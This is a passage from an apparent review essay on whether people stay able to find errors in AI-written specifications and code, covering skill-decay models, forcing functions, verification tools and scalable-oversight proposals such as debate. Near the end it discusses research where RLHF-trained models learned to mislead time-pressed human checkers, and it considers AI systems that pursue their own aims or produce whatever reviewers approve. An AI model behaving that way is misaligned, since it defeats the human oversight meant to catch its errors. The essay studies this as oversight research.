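Agarwal and colleagues also looked at GitHub, a site where people share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human-written changes. This suggests that developers did not simply become more careless as they got used to AI, although Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers did check less over time.

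AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who asked for the code counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of AI-written changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Not counting the developer is more realistic for errors that come from a misconception in the original request, because the developer may share it. Either way, GitHub's records show only that someone looked at a change, not whether they could have found an error in it.

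## Mathematical models of how checking skill is kept or lost

Nobody has followed reviewers of formal models for years to see whether they get worse at finding errors. Instead, several economists and other researchers have made assumptions about how people gain and lose skill and worked out what would follow. Gan and Gan have the most detailed model of checking. They chose its parameters to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so the detection rates it produces are not measurements of any real team.

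### Why a better checker leads to less skill

Gan and Gan treat an organisation's checking skill as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. If K is today's skill, q is the share that survives one period, and u is what practice and training add, then the next period's skill is

qK + u.

Practice means leaving some routine work for people to do by hand, which is slower than automating it. In the main illustration, q is 0.85, so an organisation that did nothing to maintain its skill would lose 15% of it each period.

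They measure skill in units of d′², the square of sensitivity, because independent sources of evidence simply add up in those units:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G.

The value 0.25 is the level people reach without the specialist training, and G is an automated checker's contribution, which falls to zero during an outage. Reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound items. The table applies this formula to a team that raises its skill from 1 to 2.

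| Checker | Errors found with skill of 1 | Errors found with skill of 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
| Strong (G = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The extra skill costs the same in each row, but with the strong checker it prevents only about two more misses per thousand errors. An organisation that trains people until extra skill costs more than the harm it prevents will therefore stop training sooner when its checker is better. Skill is still valuable in an outage, but the organisation weights that benefit by how likely an outage is.

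This organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, but it still keeps less skill because that lowers its total expected cost.

Gan and Gan's result depends on people contributing something while the checker works. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, assume instead that skill matters only when an AI system fails. Their model separates the quality of the system's output from how often the system works, and finds that fewer failures make people less necessary as a fallback but better output alone does not. Reviewing specifications seems closer to Gan and Gan's assumption, because a reviewer can find errors that the automatic checks miss even when nothing has failed, as the reviewer of the 300 AI-written specifications did.

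### When skill and the checker reinforce each other

The argument can reverse when reviewers are allowed very few false alarms. Below a false-alarm rate of about 2.28%, a better checker makes human skill *more* valuable over some range.

Suppose the limit is 1%, and the team starts with a d′² of 0.5. One more unit of evidence raises detection from about 5% to 14%, and a second unit raises it from 14% to 23%. The second unit raises detection slightly more because most errors start far below the threshold for objecting, and the first unit brings them closer to it. If a weak checker supplies the first unit, a person who supplies the second raises detection slightly more than they would have without that checker.

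This happens only while the team finds fewer than half of the errors. If the checker and untrained people together already find at least half, improving the checker still reduces the incentive to keep skill, however strict the limit on false alarms. Skill and the checker could also reinforce each other in a way the formula leaves out, for example if the checker produces evidence that only an expert can interpret.

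### What happens when the checker stops

Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has gone a long time without an outage, which is when its skill is lowest.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors found while it works | Errors found as an outage begins | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
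| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its people a little training but no routine practice. When the checker stops, they find 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% for untrained people. They make up most of the shortfall within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

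Over the whole history, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst, even though the checker is down for a fifth of the time in the long run. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. Whether the small reserve is a mistake therefore depends on what the organisation needs. If errors are more common in outages, perhaps because one software change both disables the checker and introduces bugs, the whole-history averages are too favourable to the best checker.

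An organisation might also want a guarantee that its people can always find at least half of the errors. This adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill, but adds about 15% with the strongest. Organisations that don't pay for all the harm they cause have a further reason to keep too little skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and finds 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%.

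Reviewers can quickly increase the number of errors they find, without any new skill, by accepting more false alarms. In the last row of the table, d′² without the checker is 0.25 plus slightly more than 0.48, so d′ is about 0.86. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the criterion is 1.64 and reviewers catch 21.5% of errors. If they accept 20% false alarms, the criterion falls to 0.84 and they catch 50.6% with the same d′. However, they also raise 200 mistaken objections per thousand sound items instead of 50, which a team could probably tolerate for a week but not as its normal way of working.

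Retraining is slower. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that a team needs a skill of 1 throughout an outage, loses 10% of its skill per period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. A team that starts with exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

This requirement is smaller if training was already under way or if people regain skill by checking without the tool during the outage. A team that can postpone its decisions until the checker returns may need no reserve. Mathematicians can often wait, but a team repairing a railway signalling system may not be able to.

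### Where the next experts come from

Gan and Gan's organisation can always rebuild its skill if it pays for training. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that an entire economy could run short of people who are able to check AI's work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

wage × time until an error would come to light ÷ the checker's experience.

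Errors in a formal proof can surface much sooner than errors in the statement it proves. Lean rejects a faulty proof step immediately, but a specification that fails to account for repeated items could cause no visible trouble for years. More computing power can therefore multiply the number of specifications without making it easier for a person to judge them.

Experience in this model is another leaking tank. In the simpler version, it settles at

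(routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of loss.

If AI takes over half of the routine work and people get no other practice, their experience eventually halves, and at the same wage each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that companies automate first. Experts also speed up this loss, because their corrections become training data for the systems they supervise. Realistic simulations could replace the lost practice.

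However, the equation includes doing the work and simulated practice as sources of experience but not reviewing, so much of what needs to be shown is already assumed. In Fan and Chang's trial, students who practised on AI drafts became better at finding errors in such drafts than students who wrote their own reports. If reviewing teaches even part of what writing does, losing half of the routine work would remove less than half of the experience.

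Catalini and colleagues also expect AI checkers to share the blind spots of the AI systems they check, but they don't estimate how much. Nine of the AI-written specifications in the earlier audit passed their automatic check because the AI had made the same mistake twice, so the concern is reasonable. But AI agents also led CLEVER's creators to 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER itself. If AI checkers are good enough at finding errors in statements, the supply of human experts may limit output much less than this model implies.

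A shortage of future experts might not show up in a company's accounts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) calculates that wage savings rise whether or not juniors are still becoming experts, so a manager who looks only at the wage bill can't tell whether they are.

### Losses that are hard to reverse

Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap* how a well-informed person can choose to lose skill. In their model, someone who gives a share u of their work to AI ends up with 1 − u of their potential skill. With the parameters from one of their illustrations and a moderately useful tool that helps experts and beginners equally, the best policy is to give AI 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, and a trial lasting a few weeks would record only the gains. Output then falls as skill fades, and settles 1.6% below where it began. The choice is still rational because the early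 gains outweigh the small later loss.

Caosun and Aral add that a manager who plans less far ahead than the worker does can leave the worker worse off over a whole career than if the worker had never used AI.

In other models, the outcome depends on where people start. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that people delegate more when AI appears to outperform them. Delegating lowers their skill, which makes AI look better still. A small initial difference in skill between two people can therefore become large, and a more capable AI system can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds that a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population dependent on AI after the advantage ends.

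*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a model in which the trap disappears if people keep enough practice while they work with AI. Experiments are needed to measure how much practice people keep by reviewing specifications, because the equations can't determine it.

### Whether practice builds checking skill

All of these models assume that people who practise more are better at the task. Radiology offers a partial test, because researchers can give the same images to many readers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely found about the same share of cancers as the other seven (85% and 84%) but raised fewer false alarms (34% of healthy women, compared with 44%). Counting only missed cancers would therefore hide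 the difference between the groups. Treating each group as a single reader gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the routine readers and 1.2 for the rest. This advantage is modest, and people who are good at reading mammograms may also be more likely to do it routinely.

Practice can also change the criterion. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that radiologists' sensitivity rose by 11.4% but their specificity fell by 18.5% after they worked through a training set with immediate feedback. One overall measure of accuracy fell, while another that also gives credit for locating the lesion rose. The second set contained different images, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the change.

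More practice is not always better, either. According to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*, Norwegian radiologists performed best when they read 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. Above that, their sensitivity tended to fall, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure. If an organisation made its reviewers check more specifications by hand, they could likewise miss a larger share of errors.

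The evidence from software is mixed. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites observational studies in which code had fewer bugs when its reviewers were more experienced. In an experiment on security flaws, *Less is More* (2022), developers' background and practice had almost no significant effect on whether they found the flaws. The exception was one flaw, which developers found more often if they said they considered security when writing code. Both results are compatible with a narrow skill, in which people get better at finding the errors they are used to thinking about.

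### Failures that nobody notices

Gan and Gan assume that the organisation knows when its checker has stopped working. The recovery in their table depends on this, because people start rebuilding their skill in the first period of the outage. If nobody noticed, training would continue at its usual low rate and detection would stay at about 21.5%, or could be lower, since reviewers might defer to a checker that no longer gives them useful information.

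For AI-written formal models, an unnoticed failure of the checker seems more likely than an outage. A checker that misinterprets a requirement still reports no errors. It may also fail because the work has moved to unfamiliar kinds of specification. Reviewers are weaker on these too, so testing them on ordinary specifications would overstate how well they could do without the checker.

### How fast skill fades

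The size of the reserve depends heavily on the rate of loss. Gan and Gan's team would need to start with 1.17 if it lost 5% of its skill per period instead of 10%, and with 1.95 if it lost 20%.

The largest body of evidence concerns skills that involve physical movement. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and found that people who stopped using a skill lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months. At a constant rate, they would lose about 10% of their remaining gains each month, but this figure may be quite wrong for reading specifications.

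Even among medical skills, the rate of decline varies a lot. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in defibrillation declined four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasted over a year. Much of this research follows people who have just learned a skill. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed mainly to measure decay and little data on fully qualified specialists, the closest equivalent to experienced reviewers.

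An organisation could measure how fast it loses checking skill, but it would need a lot of testing. Gan and Gan calculate that, with 100 flawed and 100 sound items, an estimate of d′² for the organisation with the intermediate checker would have a standard error of about 0.8. Without practice or training, that organisation's d′² would fall by only 0.37 in one period, so one test before and one after would be unlikely to reveal the decline.

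## Methods for keeping reviewers able to find errors

Researchers have tested very few methods of helping people find errors in formal models. They know more about how to make people think before accepting an AI system's answer, though the evidence comes mostly from tasks such as choosing food or writing programs. Those methods mainly get people to check carefully again. Having people explain or predict what a program does is meant to improve their knowledge of that program, and practice is meant to preserve their general skill.

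### Thinking before accepting an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask for it.

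| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss. Forcing hardly changed the overall score, which suggests that it also led people to reject some correct suggestions. The averages imply that people rejected about 52% of wrong suggestions and 33% of correct ones with forcing, compared with 36% and 28% with explanations alone. Counting each rejection as an objection gives a d′ of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it. On this rough estimate, forcing made people readier to object and slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad, but they were still poor at telling them apart.

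In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for pieces of writing. Some had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say how changing a key step would change the result, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse.

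People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better. In the food experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A team that lets reviewers pick their favourite design may therefore end up with a weak one.

A reviewer of a sorting specification could similarly be required to list what the specification assumes about the input and the output. The instruction has to stay that general, because mentioning repeated items would give the answer away.

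The food experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether forcing still works after months of reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past a forcing step. It also warns that adding a forcing step without extending an impossible deadline may leave reviewers less time to think about the most serious cases.

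### Working through AI-written code

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) tested seven ways of making students work through AI-generated code before they could use it. In some, students had to put shuffled lines in order, type over the code, explain parts of it or predict the values it would compute. In the Lead-and-Reveal method, they had to work out what the next step should do before they saw its line of code.

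In the first experiment, 82 students worked on four tasks, each using one method or just receiving the code with an explanation. They then wrote two similar programs alone. In the second, 42 students each used the ordinary explanation and revised versions of the two most promising methods, and later filled in missing lines without AI.

| Method | Later score, first experiment | Later score, second experiment | Time on the AI task, second experiment |
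|---|---|---|---|
| Code with an explanation | 32% | 58% | 7 min 51 s |
| Working out the next step | 58% | 55% | 14 min 17 s |
| Predicting values | 54% | 64% | 20 min 51 s |

None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. Each method in the first experiment had only ten or eleven students, and the best of several small groups often looks better than it is. That may be why the gain from working out the next step disappeared in the second experiment. The extra time was substantial in both experiments.

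Kazemitabaar and colleagues also report that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability. Students' confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26 with this method and 0.16 with the ordinary explanation. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

These results suggest that adding questions to a review does little to replace the knowledge gained by writing the code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who questioned a chatbot about its code did very well on the quiz, but they had chosen to ask, so the questions may not explain their scores. Questions might still help reviewers find errors, but these experiments could not have detected that because the later tests measured writing code.

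A less demanding approach is to make the work easier to understand. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their programs better when the agent wrote simpler code. They suggest training agents to write readable code and to discourage low-effort prompts, such as a task description that the user pasted in unchanged.

### Practising on faulty code

One of the seven methods had students find and fix three or four errors that an AI system had added to code. This method was significantly more frustrating than the ordinary explanation. Six of the 11 students said the errors confused them, and some said the hints simply gave them the corrections.

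In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) used deliberate errors on a much larger scale, in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task to an AI system, and software ran the resulting code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the software usually replaced it with a version containing a small error, such as counting each item twice or starting a loop one position too late. Even students who wrote a perfect prompt therefore usually had to repair some code.

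The analysis covers 917 students and their 2,636 attempts at five tasks. About 90% of the attempts succeeded. When the first code a student saw contained a planted error, the student's next action solved the problem 90% of the time. When the AI system had produced the error, usually because of a problem with the prompt, the rate was 51%. Students who edited the code typically changed about 4 characters when the error was planted and 24 when the AI had produced it.

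Planted errors were probably easier to fix because the software added them only to code that was otherwise correct. A course that used only planted errors would give students little practice with code that solves the wrong problem, which is the programming equivalent of a misformalisation.

The course also provides more evidence about repairing errors than about finding them. The instructions warned students that the AI system was likely to make mistakes, and failing tests showed them when it had, whereas a reviewer of a weak specification gets no such signal. Students said the exercise made them check code more carefully, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether they later found more errors without help. Fan and Chang's trial did test this, so it is better evidence that practice on AI-written work improves detection.

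### Teaching people to test a specification

Readers might notice more of a specification's faults if they try out what it allows. Siu and colleagues tested this in *Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up to their capture-the-flag experiment. Fifty-five people each judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

People in the control group judged the rules however they liked. People in the other two groups had to draw three routes that obeyed a rule and won before calling it valid, or one route that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, software told people when a route broke the rule.

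| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 min |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken and did not significantly improve accuracy. Each group had only about 15 people, so the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Most participants were not experts and had only one session, so longer training could work better.

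The instructions may have encouraged the wrong kind of search. Someone who wrongly thinks a rule is valid can draw three winning routes without looking for a losing one. When a rule was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it, so they understood what the rule allowed but had looked at the wrong examples.

One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Siu and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software display them, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would be good at finding them. Nobody has tested these ideas on specifications.

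### Translating Lean back into mathematics

Some tools are meant to help people who know what a theorem should state but can't easily read Lean. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of almost a million lines of AI-written Lean code for economics and computer science, with 20 fully formalised papers. Each paper has a short file containing only the definitions and theorem statements that a person needs to check.

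An AI model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation. It isn't shown the paper, because a model that had seen the intended theorem might silently correct a mistake in the Lean statement. A reviewer sees the translation beside the original statement and the Lean code, and records whether they match. A second model also compares the translation with the original statement.

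Back-translation can miss an error in a definition. If the library defines convexity incorrectly, the translation of a theorem that uses the definition can still contain the word "convex". Garg warns that AI judges may also share the translator's errors. He admits that he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of one algorithm in the library is right, and that people have made little use of the review page. He has not measured whether the page helps them find errors.

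### Probing a Lean statement

The tool ProofPatch looks for certain kinds of fault without needing the original text. It searches for a counterexample, checks whether the assumptions contradict each other and tries removing each assumption in turn (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A theorem with contradictory assumptions is "vacuous", meaning it is true only because no case satisfies them all.

Suppose a theorem is that n − m + m = n for natural numbers n and m, where m ≤ n. If ProofPatch removes the condition m ≤ n, it finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, where the left side is 1 because Lean's subtraction stops at zero. The condition is therefore necessary. If the proof still worked without it, the reviewer would have a reason to ask why it was there.

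Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original mathematics:

| What counts as a flag | Statements flagged | Flags that were right | Share of unfaithful statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or contradictory assumptions | 47 | 96% | 5% |
| The same, or an unnecessary assumption | 85 | 88% | 8% |

The strict flags may be more than 96% reliable. The two flags counted as wrong were for statements that are false when n = 0, a case the labellers had apparently overlooked.

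But even the broader checks missed about 850 unfaithful statements. Most of these are true and consistent but don't express what was intended. One example is the specification that requires only a sorted list. A program that always returns the empty list meets it, and the theorem stating this has no counterexample and no assumptions to remove, so these checks don't flag it.

Better checks that examine only the formula can't fully solve this, because the same formula can be right for one request and wrong for another, and such a check must give the same verdict for both. For example, a specification that ignores repeated items may suit someone who only wants to know which numbers occur, but not someone who is sorting exam marks.

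An AI judge that also sees the request can do much more. Che and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B in this role, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful statements. Of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged, however, only 40 were actually unfaithful. Stronger models may do better, but if the request leaves out something the user needs, someone who knows what is missing has to supply it.

ProofPatch also lets a reviewer lock a statement or definition after approving it, and then blocks any edit that changes its meaning. In 344 attempts by an AI agent to complete proofs, no change to a locked statement got through. Locking is a better defence than relying on the reviewer's memory, given how few people could pick out a planted word in a list they had typed themselves.

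ProofPatch also sends an approved statement back for review if a definition it depends on changes. Che and colleagues simulated approvals for 12,898 theorems in real revisions of Mathlib, and 118 had to be reviewed again. The text of 78 of these had not changed, so comparing old and new text would have missed them. Reviewers could spend their time on the few statements that need another look, but no experiment has tested whether people using ProofPatch find more errors.

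### Seeded errors, rotation and minimum practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations whose staff supervise AI agents plant known errors in the agents' output and give people who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They also recommend rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, having them regularly do the task without AI, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. These rules come from research on automation and other work, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on reviewers.

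Seeded errors could improve detection as well as measure it, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 who sets the best criterion for the error rate would find 7 or 8 of 20 real errors in 1,000 definitions. Adding 89 definitions with seeded errors would raise the share of flawed items to 10%. If the reviewer adjusted to the new rate, they would find about 13 of the real errors, but false alarms would rise from about 2 to 16. The team would also have to create the seeded errors and reliably remove them afterwards.

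A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 seeded errors could have a true catch rate from about 36% to 81%, so a team shouldn't retrain or reward someone based on one such test. If all the seeded errors are slips, such as a reversed inequality, the test is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer finds omissions. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

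Other industries require recent practice. US regulations require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty.

Nobody knows what the equivalent minimum would be for reviewers of AI-written models. A minimum could also measure the wrong skill. The pilots in Casner's study could still handle the controls but had become worse at keeping track of the flight, and a count of landings might not reveal that decline. Reviewers' unaided practice should therefore include deciding what to specify as well as writing the specification in Lean.

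### A plan for the sorting specification

Suppose an AI system has written a specification for a program that sorts exam marks. Before opening the specification, the reviewer reads the original request and writes down some inputs, with outputs that the specification should accept or reject. This takes a few minutes and gives the reviewer a view of what the program should do that doesn't depend on the AI system's explanation.

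A computer can then test the specification on these examples. The table shows the results for three versions: one that requires only a sorted output, one that also requires every item in each list to occur in the other, and one that requires a sorted permutation of the input.

| Input and output | Should it pass? | Sorted only | Sorted, items occur in both | Sorted permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
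| [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| [3, 1, 2] gives [] | No | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3] | No | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 1, 3] | No | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Next, the reviewer spends ten minutes trying to invent a useless program that meets the specification. They wait until after this to run the automatic probes and read a translation by a model that hasn't seen the request. If the reviewer also wrote the request, a second person should write their own examples based on what the users need, since the reviewer may have misunderstood those needs. Once both are satisfied, they lock the specification and the definitions of "sorted" and "permutation".

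To maintain general skill, the team could have each reviewer write one specification a month without AI, and occasionally give them one to review that has a deliberate omission. The monthly interval is a guess, and the team should adjust it if reviewers start missing more of the omissions.

The plan would still miss a requirement that nobody thinks of. If the team later uses the same specification to sort students' records by mark, two students with equal marks could swap places. A user who had already sorted the records alphabetically might need those two to stay in order, but every example in the table would give the same result whether or not they did.

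## What the evidence means for oversight that depends on human checkers

The plan for the sorting specification relies on a reviewer who can imagine what might go wrong. So do the main proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Each proposal reduces the human checker's work but still relies on some human judgement, which delegation could weaken.

### Debate and assisted evaluation

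*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which has won. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If one debater claimed that a sorting specification was complete, the other could reply that a program returning an empty list would satisfy it, and the judge would only have to check that case. This is an advantage because people can recognise errors they failed to find, as CLEVER's creators did with errors in their own specifications.

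The judge still has to know what the program is for. If a debater objects that the specification lets [3, 1, 3] become [1, 3], only someone who knows whether the program should keep repeated items can settle the dispute.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) studied a simpler method, in which people question an unreliable AI assistant before giving their own answer. The researchers chose questions that experts could answer but most participants could not, so that they could check the results. People with the assistant did better than both people without it and the assistant alone.

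Human judges have also done well in debate experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could see only in short quotations. They were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when they heard from only one, who might be defending the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters. Its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

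These judges hadn't read the story, but they had the skill to understand it. A quotation can supply a missing fact, but it can't restore a reviewer's lost sense of where specifications go wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A reviewer with the whole file open is closer to the second situation.

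### Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with three parts. A world model is a formal model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. AI may help write all three, and software can check the proof, but people have to audit the world model and the specification.

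A world model is harder to audit than a sorting specification because it has to match reality as well as somebody's intentions. Suppose a railway's safety specification requires that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track, and its world model assumes that every train can stop within 800 metres. The proof may be flawless, but wet leaves on the rails could still lengthen a train's stopping distance and cause a collision. A reviewer would need to know about trains rather than Lean to notice the faulty assumption.

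The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that can verify its safety, and to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he dropped the plan to fund a team because he expected general AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

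*Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's new director, Ammann, sets out the revised plan of May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. It now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and is focusing first on cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann accepts that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. The programme therefore aims to develop tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can supervise a much larger group of AI agents. This is a sensible target, but nobody has yet shown that such tools work well enough. In the capture-the-flag experiments, making people work through examples did not significantly improve their accuracy.

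### A judge whose ability does not change

Most of these proposals treat the judge's ability as fixed. In the original debate paper, for example, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, then used it as the judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which six pixels to reveal. The judge did not change, so the whole gain came from the debate.

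People who judge debates about specifications every day might get better at it, as students did after practising on AI-written reports. They might also stop writing specifications and slowly lose the knowledge they need to settle disputes. An afternoon-long experiment can't detect either effect. It measures how much a method helps people who learned their skills before the method existed, and later judges may learn theirs differently.

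Mitchell and colleagues point out that weaker oversight could also make later AI systems harder to oversee, because developers often train models on human feedback. Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect on a small scale in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they trained models to win the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The models did not get better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programs.

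### How good an AI draft has to be

Reviewers who miss more errors can still end up with better work if there are fewer errors to find. In the Java experiment, people missed 11.5% of the planted errors in code they had written and 20% in code they had produced with AI. Suppose these rates also hold for a formal model. If a person's own draft would contain W errors and the AI's draft contains A, delegation leaves fewer errors when

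0.20 × A < 0.115 × W, or A/W < 0.575.

The AI's draft must therefore have less than 57.5% as many errors as the person's. If the person would make 20 errors, 2.3 would remain after checking. An AI draft with 11 errors would still have 2.2 after checking, and one with 12 would have 2.4.

The break-even point depends heavily on who does the checking:

| Who checks the AI's draft | Share of errors missed | Errors the AI's draft can have, as a share of the person's |
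|---|---|---|
| The person who delegated it | 20% | Under 57.5% |
| The same person, reading only half of it | 60% | Under 19% |
| Somebody who has not seen it before | 33% | Under 35% |
| Nobody | 100% | Under 11.5% |

According to the last row, once an AI system makes fewer than 11.5% as many errors as a person, delegation leaves fewer errors even if nobody reviews the result. AI may already have passed this point for some small tasks, such as those in CLEVER, where the best AI agent wrote specifications much more reliably than people had. For work like this, a decline in reviewers' skill is a poor reason to go back to writing everything by hand.

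The same rates may not apply to large models. The Java methods were short, the participants had recently seen a correct version, and most of the planted errors were slips. In a model with thousands of definitions, many errors come from how the parts fit together. The writer of one part may be no better at finding these errors than a reviewer, which would favour delegation. But a reviewer may have time to read only a fraction of the model, which would count against delegation.

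The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose a person's draft has eight slips and two omissions, and an AI's draft has three omissions and no slips. If the writer misses 10% of slips and 50% of omissions when checking the first draft, 1.8 errors remain on average. If a reviewer misses 60% of omissions in the AI's draft, 1.8 errors remain there too. The AI made 30% as many errors, but delegation doesn't reduce the number that remain, because the AI's errors are all of the kind that people find hardest to see. These rates are invented, but AI drafts that have already passed automatic tests probably do contain a larger share of hard-to-see errors.

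Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are accidental. People also want oversight to catch an AI system that pursues aims of its own, or that has learned to produce whatever reviewers approve. Such a system's errors would tend to be ones its reviewers miss, as they were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A low error rate on ordinary work is weak evidence about this risk, so the last row of the table doesn't justify removing human review from safety decisions.

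### The argument that checkers must first be builders

Osano argues that checking work can require more competence than doing it when no quick test exists, since it is easier to avoid making a convincing mistake than to notice someone else's. For example, no quick test can show whether a population is better described by exponential growth or by growth that levels off.

Osano draws two rules for teaching mathematics from this. Students should build competence in a kind of work before they delegate it, and they should delegate only what they can verify. Osano distinguishes AI from calculators, which people also once feared. Calculators did little harm, Osano argues, because students learned the basics first and because the machines could only calculate, so students still had to build models and proofs themselves. AI can produce plausible work at every level, which removes the second protection.

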